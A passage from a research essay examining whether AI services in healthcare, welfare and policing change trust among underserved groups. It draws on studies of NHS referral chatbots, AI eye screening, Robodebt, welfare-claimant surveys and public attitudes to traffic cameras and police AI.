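The first two columns below show how much referrals changed. The odds ratios come from *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, a review for the NHS by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues.

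| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Services with a form | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +17.5% | +6% | 1.10 |
| Asian | +39% | +8% | 1.29 |
| Black | +40% | +4% | 1.35 |
| Nonbinary | +179% | −5% | 2.95 |

(The published figure for everyone is +15%, but referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070, which is 17.5%.)

The odds ratios closely match the growth in one column divided by the growth in the other. For Black patients, 1.40 divided by 1.04 is 1.35, so referrals were about 35% higher than if they had grown only as fast as in the comparison services. The figure for nonbinary patients is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1 to 4.2, but even the low end would be a doubling.

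Some of these patients may have come forward because they did not have to face a person. Habicht and colleagues analysed 42,332 comments that patients left after referring themselves, and people from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender-minority interviewees likewise preferred referring themselves because it gave them anonymity and let them avoid judgment. Among Asian and Black patients, the theme that stood out was realising they needed treatment, which they were more likely to mention than white patients were. The comments averaged only 51 characters, so they are thin evidence about anyone's motives.

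The absence of a person also cannot be the whole reason the chatbot did better, because the ordinary online form did not involve a human either, as Sin (2024) notes in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*. Unlike the 2014 experiment with Ellie, this study did not compare software with a person. Sin suggests that the chatbot seemed to accompany people through a long list of questions, some of them upsetting, and that many might otherwise have given up.

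Habicht and colleagues did not assign the chatbot to services at random. A service that buys a chatbot may also advertise it, or may already be trying harder than other services to reach minority patients. Matching services on past referrals, recovery rates and waiting times would not remove either difference.

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, reports in its *Committee discussion* that most of the researchers who published studies of the chatbot Limbic Access had ties to its developer. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, another study of the chatbot, acknowledges that some of its authors developed and commercialised it. NICE did not think this invalidated the findings, but stressed the need for independent research. In July 2025 it allowed services to use Limbic Access and a rival product on condition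 that they gather more evidence.

More referrals may not lead to more treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* examined Talking Therapies, then called IAPT, in four south London boroughs. Most minority ethnic groups were less likely than white British patients to be assessed after referral, and those who were assessed were less likely to have a treatment session. The chatbot did not lengthen waiting times in Habicht and colleagues' study, but if it brings in more Black patients and the service then loses them before assessment or treatment, they will have a new reason to distrust the service.

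Some people with the most to fear may not use a chatbot at all. NICE warns that people experiencing domestic violence or insecure housing may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality. In the American survey *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, 67.4% of 329 people agreed to try a mental health chatbot, and those who already had treatment or health insurance were more likely to agree.

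### Eye tests and phone calls

AI has also helped underserved patients get medical tests. People with diabetes need a yearly eye test because the disease can damage the retina without causing early symptoms. Starting in 2020, Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large American health system, gave some of its primary care clinics an AI that examines photographs of the retina and makes the diagnosis itself. Its other clinics continued to refer patients to an eye specialist.

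*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared rates of testing for the disease in 2019 and 2021, among more than 17,000 patients each year. The share of Black patients who were tested rose by 12.2 percentage points at clinics that adopted the AI and fell by 0.6 points at the others. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the share tested rose by 13.7 points at the AI clinics and fell by 4.9 points elsewhere. The share of White patients tested at the AI clinics rose by 5.8 points.

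These gains may have had nothing to do with how patients felt about specialists. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American patients named transport, lack of free time and inconvenience as the main obstacles to eye tests. The AI let patients have the test at a clinic they were already visiting. A human expert reading the photographs remotely might have helped for the same reason, if the result came as quickly.

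Asian patients and those who preferred a language other than English showed little improvement at the AI clinics, although both groups were small. Huang and colleagues suggest that low trust in AI or worries about data might be part of the reason, but they did not measure either.

People can use such a service without thinking highly of AI. In *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, a British survey on AI in the NHS's diabetic eye screening, Black and Asian respondents viewed AI less positively than white respondents, and most patients wanted humans to keep leading the screening. The two studies covered different people in different countries, so they do not conflict. But a Black patient in Baltimore who accepts an AI eye test because it saves a day off work may be relying on it, in Baier's sense, rather than trusting it.

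An AI can also contact patients who have lost touch with a health system. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* (2025) reports that an AI called Ana phoned 1,878 patients of WellSpan Health, in Pennsylvania and Maryland, over one week. The patients were due for bowel-cancer screening and had no active online account. Ana offered, in English or Spanish, to send them a home test kit, and 18.2% of the Spanish speakers and 7.1% of the English speakers accepted.

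Ana also reached a larger share of Spanish speakers than of English speakers, but even among the patients it reached, about 26% of Spanish speakers accepted, compared with 13% of English speakers. This is encouraging, since Hispanic Americans have lower screening rates than white Americans. However, no human callers made the same offer, so a Spanish-speaking nurse might have done as well or better. The study also had no data on how many people completed the test, and some of the researchers worked for Ana's developer, Hippocratic AI.

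### Going on to see a specialist

An AI would do more for a patient's relationship with medicine if the patient went to see a doctor after using it. Two randomised trials offer some evidence of this. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* compared AI eye tests with referral to a specialist in a racially diverse group of young people with diabetes. More of those offered the AI test completed an eye exam, even though the researchers gave the other group extra education about why the exam mattered. Patients the AI diagnosed with eye disease were also more likely to get follow-up care.

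*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a trial in Rwanda in which an AI identified 275 patients who needed to see an eye specialist. Of those who got the AI's result immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human to grade their images. Patients were evidently willing to act on an AI's result, but the trial changed both who gave the result and how soon it came, so a prompt human result might have worked just as well. People who have just learned that they could lose their sight also have a strong reason to see a specialist, even one they don't trust.

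AI has widened access to eye tests, and probably to therapy referrals, for some groups that medicine has served badly, but we don't know whether it has made anyone less mistrustful of medicine. The studies in England, at Johns Hopkins and at WellSpan counted referrals, eye tests and requests for kits, all of which can rise while mistrust stays the same. The Johns Hopkins patients were already seeing a primary care doctor, and people in treatment may rarely be the most mistrustful. In *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, only 3.9% of liver-cancer patients reported high medical mistrust, although 14.2% of Black patients did.

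Lee and Rich measured mistrust only once, and their participants never received any care. To find out whether an AI eye test rebuilds trust, a researcher could give new patients the same questionnaire before the test and a year later, and compare them with patients tested by a person.

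## Welfare: claimants facing automated benefit offices

Claimants cannot take their claims to another benefit office, whereas patients who dislike a clinic's chatbot can often find another clinic. They also know things that most other people don't, such as how long a household can last without a payment and how hard it is to prove what someone earned three years ago. Some will also have heard what happened when governments automated the search for overpaid benefits.

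### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took officials out of most decisions about who owed the government money. Its central calculation was a division, and it used no AI in the modern sense. A royal commission and a federal court have since described in detail how removing officials from these decisions affected people.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces an overview of the scheme by Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the tax office's figures with what recipients had declared. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the department's system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period.

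Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. When the department spreads that over 26 fortnights, the student seems to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits and hidden it. The department would then demand some of the benefit back, and could add a 10% penalty.

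The department had good reason to know that averaging did not work. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers advised the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year. They looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply details. From late 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off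 the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Some recipients did not want to ask former employers for payslips because it meant revealing that they had been on benefits. Officers no longer contacted employers for them, so automation added to their embarrassment, whereas in several of the disclosure experiments taking a person out of the conversation spared people embarrassment. Other recipients logged on and confirmed that the employer's total was correct, as the letter instructed. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average that total and bill them for the result, so they could be billed for money they did not owe even though they had answered truthfully.

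The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving a new settlement. The judgment also refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to Robodebt. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that people took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay debts they were told were due within weeks. Compensation is slower. Services Australia expects the first payments from the new A$475 million settlement between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

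Automation was only partly to blame for the false debts. A caseworker who followed the same averaging rule would have produced them too. Ministers and officials chose the rule and kept defending it after the errors became public in early 2017, which was institutional indifference at the very least. But no department could have applied the rule by hand to so many people so quickly, and an officer who opened the student's file might have noticed that the job ended in December. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did".

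The commission also concluded that the scheme "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt*. This conclusion is a judgment rather than a measurement, but people who sold a car to pay a false debt are unlikely to have trusted the office more afterwards.

### Risk scores in the Netherlands, uniform rules in Belgium

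In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes over a small paperwork error. A parliamentary inquiry condemned this in December 2020 as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The authority had used a risk model to help choose which applications to check, and an applicant's score depended partly on whether they were a Dutch citizen. People wrote and enforced the harsh repayment rules, but the model helped determine which families faced them.

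Smart Check, the Amsterdam pilot, led to investigations rather than bills. It gave each welfare application a risk score based on municipal records, including addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, and passed high-scoring applications to staff. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, including immigrants, women and parents, and often left applicants without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The Society gives no figures, so the size of the disparity is hard to judge. The city suspended the pilot after criticism from campaigners, lawyers and researchers.

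All three systems looked for people who were being overpaid, but offices can also automate the calculation of what people should get. Belgium's REDI system applies fixed rules to work out how much financial support a family needs. *Fostering the Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States* (Saikkonen and Choroszewicz, 2025), an introduction to a set of field studies, reports that REDI has made the form and amount of monthly support more uniform, but that considerable differences remain between local agencies. These differences reflect the agencies' finances and norms. A family's support therefore still depends partly on which agency is using the system, which complicates the argument that a machine treats everyone alike.

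### Faster decisions with more wrongful rejections

To find out what claimants would accept, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people about benefit decisions that an AI would make faster than an official, usually while rejecting more valid claims. Their paper, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, reports three surveys run through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

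| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| What they compared | An official and an AI | An official and an AI | Two AI programs |
| Wait for an official's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0% to 50% |
| Extra wrongful rejections by the AI | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 50% |

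In the first two surveys, people rated each combination of speed and accuracy from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Americans rated 36 combinations and Britons rated 20. About half of each survey's participants answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as someone in the other group would.

Participants in both countries would trade some accuracy for speed. For each week saved, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and Britons accepted 5 points more. These figures differ largely because a week was a quarter of the British wait but only an eighth of the American one. For each 1% cut in the wait, both groups accepted an increase of about 0.2 points, which is also what Dong and colleagues found in the third survey.

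Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The US gap was widest, at about 13 points, when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

A gap of six points is modest. British participants' answers about an AI exactly as fast and accurate as an official had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so the average British gap is about a fifth of the usual spread between individuals. If answers followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be warier of the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time. But the gap runs in the same direction in both countries and across all the combinations.

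The third survey gives a better idea of what claimants care about. Participants chose one AI program from each of 30 pairs, so a general dislike of AI could not determine their choices. Claimants gave wrongful rejections nearly as much weight as non-claimants did (about 9% less), but they gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

This is surprising, because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. Another possible reason is that people who already receive a benefit are no longer waiting for it and mainly want to keep it. Some may also have doubted that a fast decision would go their way.

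Agencies like to advertise how quickly they process claims. Dong and colleagues quote an Australian government report for 2019–20, according to which the agency processed 1.3 million claims for JobSeeker, an unemployment benefit, in 55 days, a volume that would normally take two and a half years. That speed must have mattered a great deal to people who had just lost a job, but it may be less impressive to someone who has been on the benefit for a year and is worried about a letter saying that they owe some of it back.

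### Why this is not yet evidence about distrust

Dong and colleagues did not measure distrust of the benefit office, and claimants differ from other people in many other ways, so the study does not show that claimants reject AI because they distrust the office. They may even trust the agency more than the public does, as its recent customers did in the Department for Work and Pensions' survey. If so, their preference for officials is what we would expect from the substitution argument.

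The surveys could not test that argument directly. The AI was never more accurate than the official, and participants were not told that officials might be prejudiced. Claimants who expected a caseworker to discriminate could not choose a slower but fairer AI. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real officials make mistakes and may discriminate, and they suggest studying other trade-offs.

The sample may also understate how wary claimants are. Everyone in it was comfortable enough online to take paid surveys on Prolific, and the people who struggle most with a digital benefit office are unlikely to do that.

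### Non-claimants guess wrong

Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US. In the UK, they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though Dong and colleagues paid people an extra 3 pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average. There was no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant, or expected to claim soon.

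British claimants did much better at guessing what non-claimants wanted. Their guesses were 0.9 points too low on average, an error small enough to be due to chance. Dong and colleagues relate this to the sociological idea that marginalised groups have more reason to learn how the majority thinks than the majority has to learn how they think. Claimants, for example, have to anticipate what officials and taxpayers will find acceptable.

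The evidence for this asymmetry is strongest in the British survey, where Dong and colleagues had predicted in advance that non-claimants would guess badly. In the first American survey, claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, but the sample included too few claimants to distinguish that from the non-claimants' 6.4-point error. Dong and colleagues had not preregistered predictions for that survey, and they call its analyses exploratory in an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024).

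In the third survey, non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 points and about accuracy by 4.9 points. Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their interest in accuracy by a substantial 8.0 points. Non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three surveys, while claimants made fewer mistakes about non-claimants but still misjudged them in some respects.

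This matters for any government that consults the public before automating benefits. In a representative American sample, about four people in five are non-claimants, so the average answer will be close to theirs. With a gap of 5.9 points, the overall average would be only about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'. Asking well-meaning people to put themselves in a claimant's place would not correct this, because they would probably guess that claimants are keener than they are. (Dong and colleagues argue for involving potential claimants in the design instead.)

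### A right to appeal

In a UK study by Dong and colleagues, a right to appeal did not make people significantly more willing to let an AI decide benefit claims (p = 0.21), though it might be expected to reassure those who mainly fear wrongful rejection. The researchers told some participants that a claimant who was unhappy with the AI's decision could appeal to public servants, and these participants believed more strongly than the others that an appeal was possible. The Max Planck Society's summary reports that the information slightly increased trust in the AI, but any such increase made little difference to who people wanted to decide their claim.

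Claimants still have to pay rent while they wait for the outcome of an appeal, and appealing takes time and effort that an accurate first decision would have saved. Some people may have assumed that they could appeal an official's decision too, in which case the right to appeal the AI's decision would only have matched what they expected from an official.

Robodebt gives claimants another reason to doubt appeals. People could challenge their debts at a tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the department obeyed the orders in those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won. To appeal, people also needed some idea of how the department had calculated the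 debt, which the notices did not explain.

The British participants were judging an imaginary system, and we don't know whether any of them had heard of Robodebt. The experiment also tested only a brief statement that appeals existed. A claimant who had watched a neighbour win an appeal in a week might have reacted differently. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) considered a clear path to review essential. It would be a mistake to drop appeals because they don't make AI more popular, since wrongly rejected claimants need them.

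### Expected loss of trust in government

British participants also rated whether their trust in the government would fall or rise if it replaced public servants with each AI program. These ratings correlated strongly with their willingness to let the program decide, at 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The programs people least wanted were also the ones they expected to damage their trust most, but this does not show that disliking a program causes the loss of trust. If a program wrongly rejects many more claims, people have good reason to rate it low on both questions. People may also keep their answers consistent when they answer two questions in a row about the same program on similar scales.

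We also can't tell from a correlation whether trust would fall overall. The correlation would be just as high if everyone expected to trust the government more after automation, as long as they expected a smaller gain from the worse programs. Participants were also predicting their reactions to a policy they had just read about. People who expect to be outraged may have forgotten the matter by the next election, and those who expect not to mind may feel differently when their own claim is rejected.

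Among both claimants and non-claimants, expected trust correlated more strongly with accuracy (about 0.4) than with speed (between 0.2 and 0.25). A government that cares about trust should therefore be reluctant to accept more wrongful rejections in exchange for faster decisions, even though many people say they would accept that trade-off.

### Chatbots that help people claim

An AI can help people apply for a benefit without having any role in deciding whether they get it. Claimants have less to fear from an AI used this way, and it can spare them a long wait on the phone. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, which draws on the organisation's work with American state governments, found that people often use government services on the move, for instance on a bus, at a playground or between jobs, when they can't easily sit on hold. In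 Maryland, the organisation worked on a chatbot for Summer EBT, which helps families buy food for their children during the school holidays. The chatbot helped parents work out whether they needed to apply and let them update their address.

Code for America advises agencies to start small with this kind of help, using buttons and prepared answers to common questions, and says a chatbot need not use generative AI at first. That advice is cautious, since language models in late 2026 can handle far more complicated conversations. But a better conversation would not have fixed the main problem Code for America ran into in New York.

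New York's food programme for mothers and young children, WIC, had a virtual assistant called Wanda. Nearly half of Wanda's users thought they were starting an application, when it could only give information. Someone who believes they have applied for food assistance and then hears nothing may well conclude that the office has ignored them.

Code for America and the state tried adding a live chat with staff, but it helped less than one might expect. Local agencies run the programme, and the state's chat staff had no access to their systems, so they often had to refer people to a local agency. The state decided to improve what people could do through Wanda rather than invest in live chat. For an applicant who wants to know what has happened to a claim, a friendly person who can't look it up is not much better than a chatbot.

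Code for America also reports that trust is "easily eroded" when a bot works badly, and that people often blame the agency as well as the tool. This comes from experience with real applicants, which most of the experiments lack. But Code for America helps design these systems and gives no measurements of trust, so its claim that a well-designed chatbot can build trust is plausible but unproven.

Benefit agencies now also use AI to answer their phones. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, introduced an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025. A phone agent could suit people who have no internet connection or can't read well. The share of calls it completes without staff would be a poor measure of success, though, because callers who give up in frustration don't reach staff either. It would be better to ask callers a week later whether their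 problem is solved and whether they would call again.

### People pushed online

Some claimants cannot use a digital service without help, however well it works. The field studies that Saikkonen and Choroszewicz introduce mostly concern websites and online forms rather than AI, but these claimants would have the same difficulty with a chatbot on the same website. In the Netherlands, people with low literacy often relied on trusted relatives or neighbours to deal with digital services for them. When a screen replaces the official, claimants who need a neighbour's help may have to tell that neighbour, whom they will see again, about their income, debts or health.

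Other claimants went to Dutch public libraries, which offered help with computers. The librarians could explain how to log in but had no training in the welfare system, so they often couldn't answer claimants' questions, which frustrated both groups. Saikkonen and Choroszewicz note that digital services work well for better-off people with simple needs and much less well for people in complicated situations, who are most likely to need a benefit office.

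Chatbots for victims of domestic violence have a similar weakness. They may make it easier to seek help, but they are poor at assessing a person's situation, so the victim may have to work out what help to ask for. A caseworker who noticed a claimant kept glancing at the door might ask about a problem the claimant would never have raised.

The clearest account of lost trust comes from a study by Palukka and colleagues of people in mental health rehabilitation. Dealing with digital administration, particularly to claim benefits, left them distrustful of public authorities and made them feel unreliable, insignificant and inferior. This comes closer to erosion, as defined earlier, than anything in the surveys, because they were describing dealings with real offices. However, the study had no comparison group using a staffed counter, and a long paper form and a brusque clerk might have made them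 feel much the same. An AI that explained each question in plain language and could check what had happened to the claim might make the process less humiliating for those able to use it.

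## Policing: cameras, chatbots and people who fear the police

Robodebt hurt people partly because no official looked at their files, but in policing, people may fear the officer. An officer who stops a driver for running a red light may also search, arrest or, in rare cases, shoot them, whereas a camera only leads to a fine in the post. People who fear the police might therefore welcome a machine that keeps officers away, even if its decisions are no fairer than an officer's.

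Fear of the police is common among Black Americans. *The American racial divide in fear of the police* reports a survey of 1,150 people in which about half of Black respondents would rather be robbed or burgled than have unprovoked contact with officers. Most white respondents felt safe. Past mistreatment by the police helped explain the difference.

Police can also use AI to decide where to send officers or to track people's movements. An AI that takes an officer's place can spare people an encounter with the police, but one that directs officers can lead to more encounters. Someone could easily welcome a traffic camera but object to software that picks which streets to patrol.

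### A camera or an officer at the junction

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether people's view of a traffic camera depends on the race of the local police. In December 2019, they showed 394 Americans (116 Black and 278 white) a made-up news story about a local government deciding whether to station a police officer or install a red-light camera at a junction with a traffic problem. Each participant saw the story with a photo of either two Black or two white officers, then rated both options for fairness and personal preference.

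Université Laval's summary of the experiment, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, gives the percentages below for Black respondents. The ranges are a rough calculation that assumes 58 Black respondents saw each photo.

| Black respondents who... | White officers in photo | Black officers in photo | Gap, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferred the camera | 59% | 43% | 16 | −2 to 34 |
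| rated the camera higher (probably for fairness) | 69% | 45% | 24 | 7 to 41 |
| put the chance of a search among the two most important factors in fairness | 36% | 16% | 20 | 5 to 36 |

The second row is probably about fairness, because the summary describes it as covering both fairness and preference but gives a separate figure for preference. The summary also calls the 16-point gap statistically significant, but the gap falls just short of significance in the rough calculation. Miller and Keiser may have used a less strict test or adjusted for other differences between the groups. The evidence for the other two gaps is stronger. Among white respondents, the officers' race made no significant difference.

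Fewer than half of Black respondents chose the camera when the officers were Black, so they did not simply prefer machines. But without a group who read the story with no photo, we can't know whether the white officers made the camera look better, the Black officers made it look worse, or both. An earlier outline of the experiment, *Humans or Machines*, included such a group.

In that outline, the officer would also stand at the junction 24 hours a day. If participants in the final version imagined something similar, some may have chosen the camera because they did not want police there permanently, whatever they thought of officers' decisions about red lights.

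The answers about searches suggest why policing might differ from welfare. When Gaozhao and colleagues offered a choice of welfare reviewers, Black respondents had no clear preference between an algorithm and an official of another race. A welfare reviewer can wrongly reject an application, but a police officer can also search a driver's car. The substitution argument is about prejudice in decisions, and fear of a search gives some drivers another reason to choose the machine.

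In an article for general readers, Keiser and Miller point out that the result also supports hiring more minority officers, because Black respondents were less likely to think the camera fairer when the officers were Black. Changing a police force's staff would take much longer than installing a camera, but it would also affect encounters unrelated to traffic.

### How far a red-light camera resembles AI

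A red-light camera records a car if it crosses the line while the light is red. It can apply this fixed rule without learning from past police decisions or estimating how likely the driver is to offend again. Miller and Keiser's participants could reasonably expect that a driver's race would not affect whether the camera recorded a violation.

They would have less reason to expect this of a system trained on police records, which could keep sending officers to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most heavily. Even the Australian cameras used to catch drivers holding phones have a harder task than red-light cameras, because their software has to judge whether the dark object in someone's hand is a phone or a wallet. It may make more mistakes about some drivers than others.

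The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's wish to avoid officers than about their trust in AI. The finding about avoidance could apply to other AI systems that replace an officer, such as phone-detection cameras, but it should not apply to facial recognition that helps officers decide whom to stop, because people would still face the encounter they wanted to avoid.

### Presenting cameras as protection from the police

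Ralph, Barajas and colleagues (2022) tested whether people support traffic cameras more when told that cameras reduce contact with the police (*Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?*). They questioned 1,468 US adults, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool*.

Some participants read a short description of cameras that would ticket drivers by mail for speeding or running red lights. Others read a longer one, which Streetsblog New York City's *Support For Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context* (2022) reproduces. They read that police pull over Black and Hispanic drivers more often in daylight, when officers can see a driver's race, but not after dark. They also read that stops occasionally lead to violence and even death, and that cameras would reduce both the bias and the violence.

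Support was 57% with the short description and 71% with the longer one. Ralph and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.18). Starting from 57%, that interval is compatible with a rise to anywhere between about 60% and 81%. The longer description did not raise support in every group, but it did not produce a backlash among white people, conservatives or those who approve of racial profiling.

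The longer description combined several claims, so we can't tell which of them persuaded people. One claim was that white, Black and Hispanic drivers would be "equally likely to get a ticket", which is doubtful. Streetsblog New York City cites a ProPublica investigation in Chicago, where 38% of speed-camera tickets went to residents of majority-Black ZIP codes that had 27% of the population. The city had not concentrated its cameras in those areas. Streetsblog found that speed cameras were evenly spread in New York too, but some communities of colour still got more tickets. It blames the wide, fast roads that planners built through these neighbourhoods and have not made safer.

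So a camera can apply the same rule to every car while the fines fall more heavily on Black neighbourhoods. If a city won support by promising equal treatment and its tickets were then as unevenly distributed as Chicago's, it would have broken a commitment, in Hawley's sense, to the people it had tried to reassure.

Where drivers can lose their licences over unpaid fines, a camera may also just postpone an encounter with police. A driver who can't afford the fine may later face something worse than an ordinary traffic stop, because driving with a suspended licence can lead to arrest. Streetsblog cites a Legal Aid Society report that 88% of people arrested in New York City in 2021 for driving with a suspended licence were people of colour.

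This support for cameras does not amount to trust in the police. The message, like Bigman and colleagues' text about prejudiced doctors, made the machine more attractive by describing the faults of the people it would replace. Someone who came to favour cameras after reading it might well trust officers less.

### AI that helps the police watch and patrol

Keiser and Miller warn that automated systems can expand surveillance by making it cheaper and less noticeable. A red-light camera needs to keep pictures only of cars that break the rule, but a licence plate reader can log every passing car, so police can later look up where a driver has been. A driver might be glad not to be stopped at a junction and still object to having their movements logged.

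*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, cites an experiment in which people who initially had high trust in the police expressed less trust after reading about licence plate readers. This is some evidence that surveillance can damage trust, though the effect may not last, since people answered straight after reading about the technology. The paper also cites earlier research in which white respondents were up to six times more likely than others to support plate readers.

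In their own experiment, between November 2021 and January 2022, about 4,200 American adults each read about one of eight plans for using AI. The local sheriff or the FBI would use it either to predict where crime was likely, so that officers could go there, or to review officers' cases for signs of misconduct. In half of the plans, the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every plan mentioned critics' worries about errors and privacy.

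People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's AI and to let it use their personal data. But average support was 2.84 for the sheriff's plans and 2.76 for the FBI's, both a little below the neutral midpoint.

Schiff and colleagues say people preferred the sheriff because a local office is closer to the community and knows it better. Party must also have affected the preference. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, whereas strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs identify as Republicans, so an experiment with a city police chief might have produced different results.

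The agency's admission that it lacked expertise had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. This is worrying if people are supposed to be judging trustworthiness, because an agency that can't use a tool properly should be trusted less with it. Some readers may have credited the agency for its honesty, which would have offset their doubts. Or they may have already had a firm opinion of the sheriff or the FBI and paid little attention to the details.

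Differences by race were modest. Black respondents were less supportive than other respondents of predicting crime relative to reviewing officers' conduct, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Trust, willingness to share data and willingness to pay taxes showed no such difference. One result this close to the usual threshold is weak evidence when four outcomes were tested.

Democrats felt less warmly towards the police than Republicans did, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but strong Democrats supported both uses of AI more than strong Republicans did. Support for predictive policing averaged 2.99 among strong Democrats and 2.70 among strong Republicans. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may prefer the risk of a biased algorithm to that of a biased officer. If so, people who distrust the police could support police AI for much the same reason that Miller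 and Keiser's Black respondents chose the camera.

Two surveys from 2026 make that less likely. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?* asked 952 people about 13 police uses of AI and found that conservatives were more supportive of all 13. *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, by Guler, Kula and Boke, surveyed 583 people in three northeastern states and found more support for police AI among those with more confidence in law enforcement and among those who favoured police funding.

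The two surveys' findings on politics may differ because of their samples or their questions. Schiff and colleagues surveyed likely voters and compared parties, while the newer survey recruited people through Prolific and compared political orientations. Opinion may also have changed in the years between the surveys. In Gallup's polls, Republicans' confidence in the police jumped between 2024 and 2025 while Democrats' fell, and some Democrats may have turned against police AI at the same time.

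In *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, members of racial and ethnic minorities supported predictive policing and facial recognition less, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for politics and other characteristics. Race could still matter. If bad experiences with the police push some Black Americans towards liberal views, holding politics constant removes part of the effect of those experiences.

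On balance, people with little confidence in the police seem less keen on police AI. This is compatible with Miller and Keiser's result because the camera would do officers' work in their place. Most of the AI in these surveys would instead help officers do their work, and people who fear the police have little reason to want them better equipped.

### Bobbi, a chatbot for non-emergencies

Police forces also use AI to talk to the public. In November 2025, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary, which together serve more than four million people in southern England, launched an AI assistant called Bobbi. Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025) reports that, at launch, Bobbi answered common questions using only information the forces supplied. People couldn't use it to report a crime or in place of 999, the emergency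 number. If it couldn't answer, or if someone asked for a person, it passed the chat to a human operator, available day and night.

Bobbi also alerts a human supervisor in the background when someone mentions domestic abuse, stalking or sexual assault, according to Salesforce, the American software company whose platform it runs on. It then offers the person a live chat with an operator, who can read the conversation so far, so victims do not have to repeat their story.

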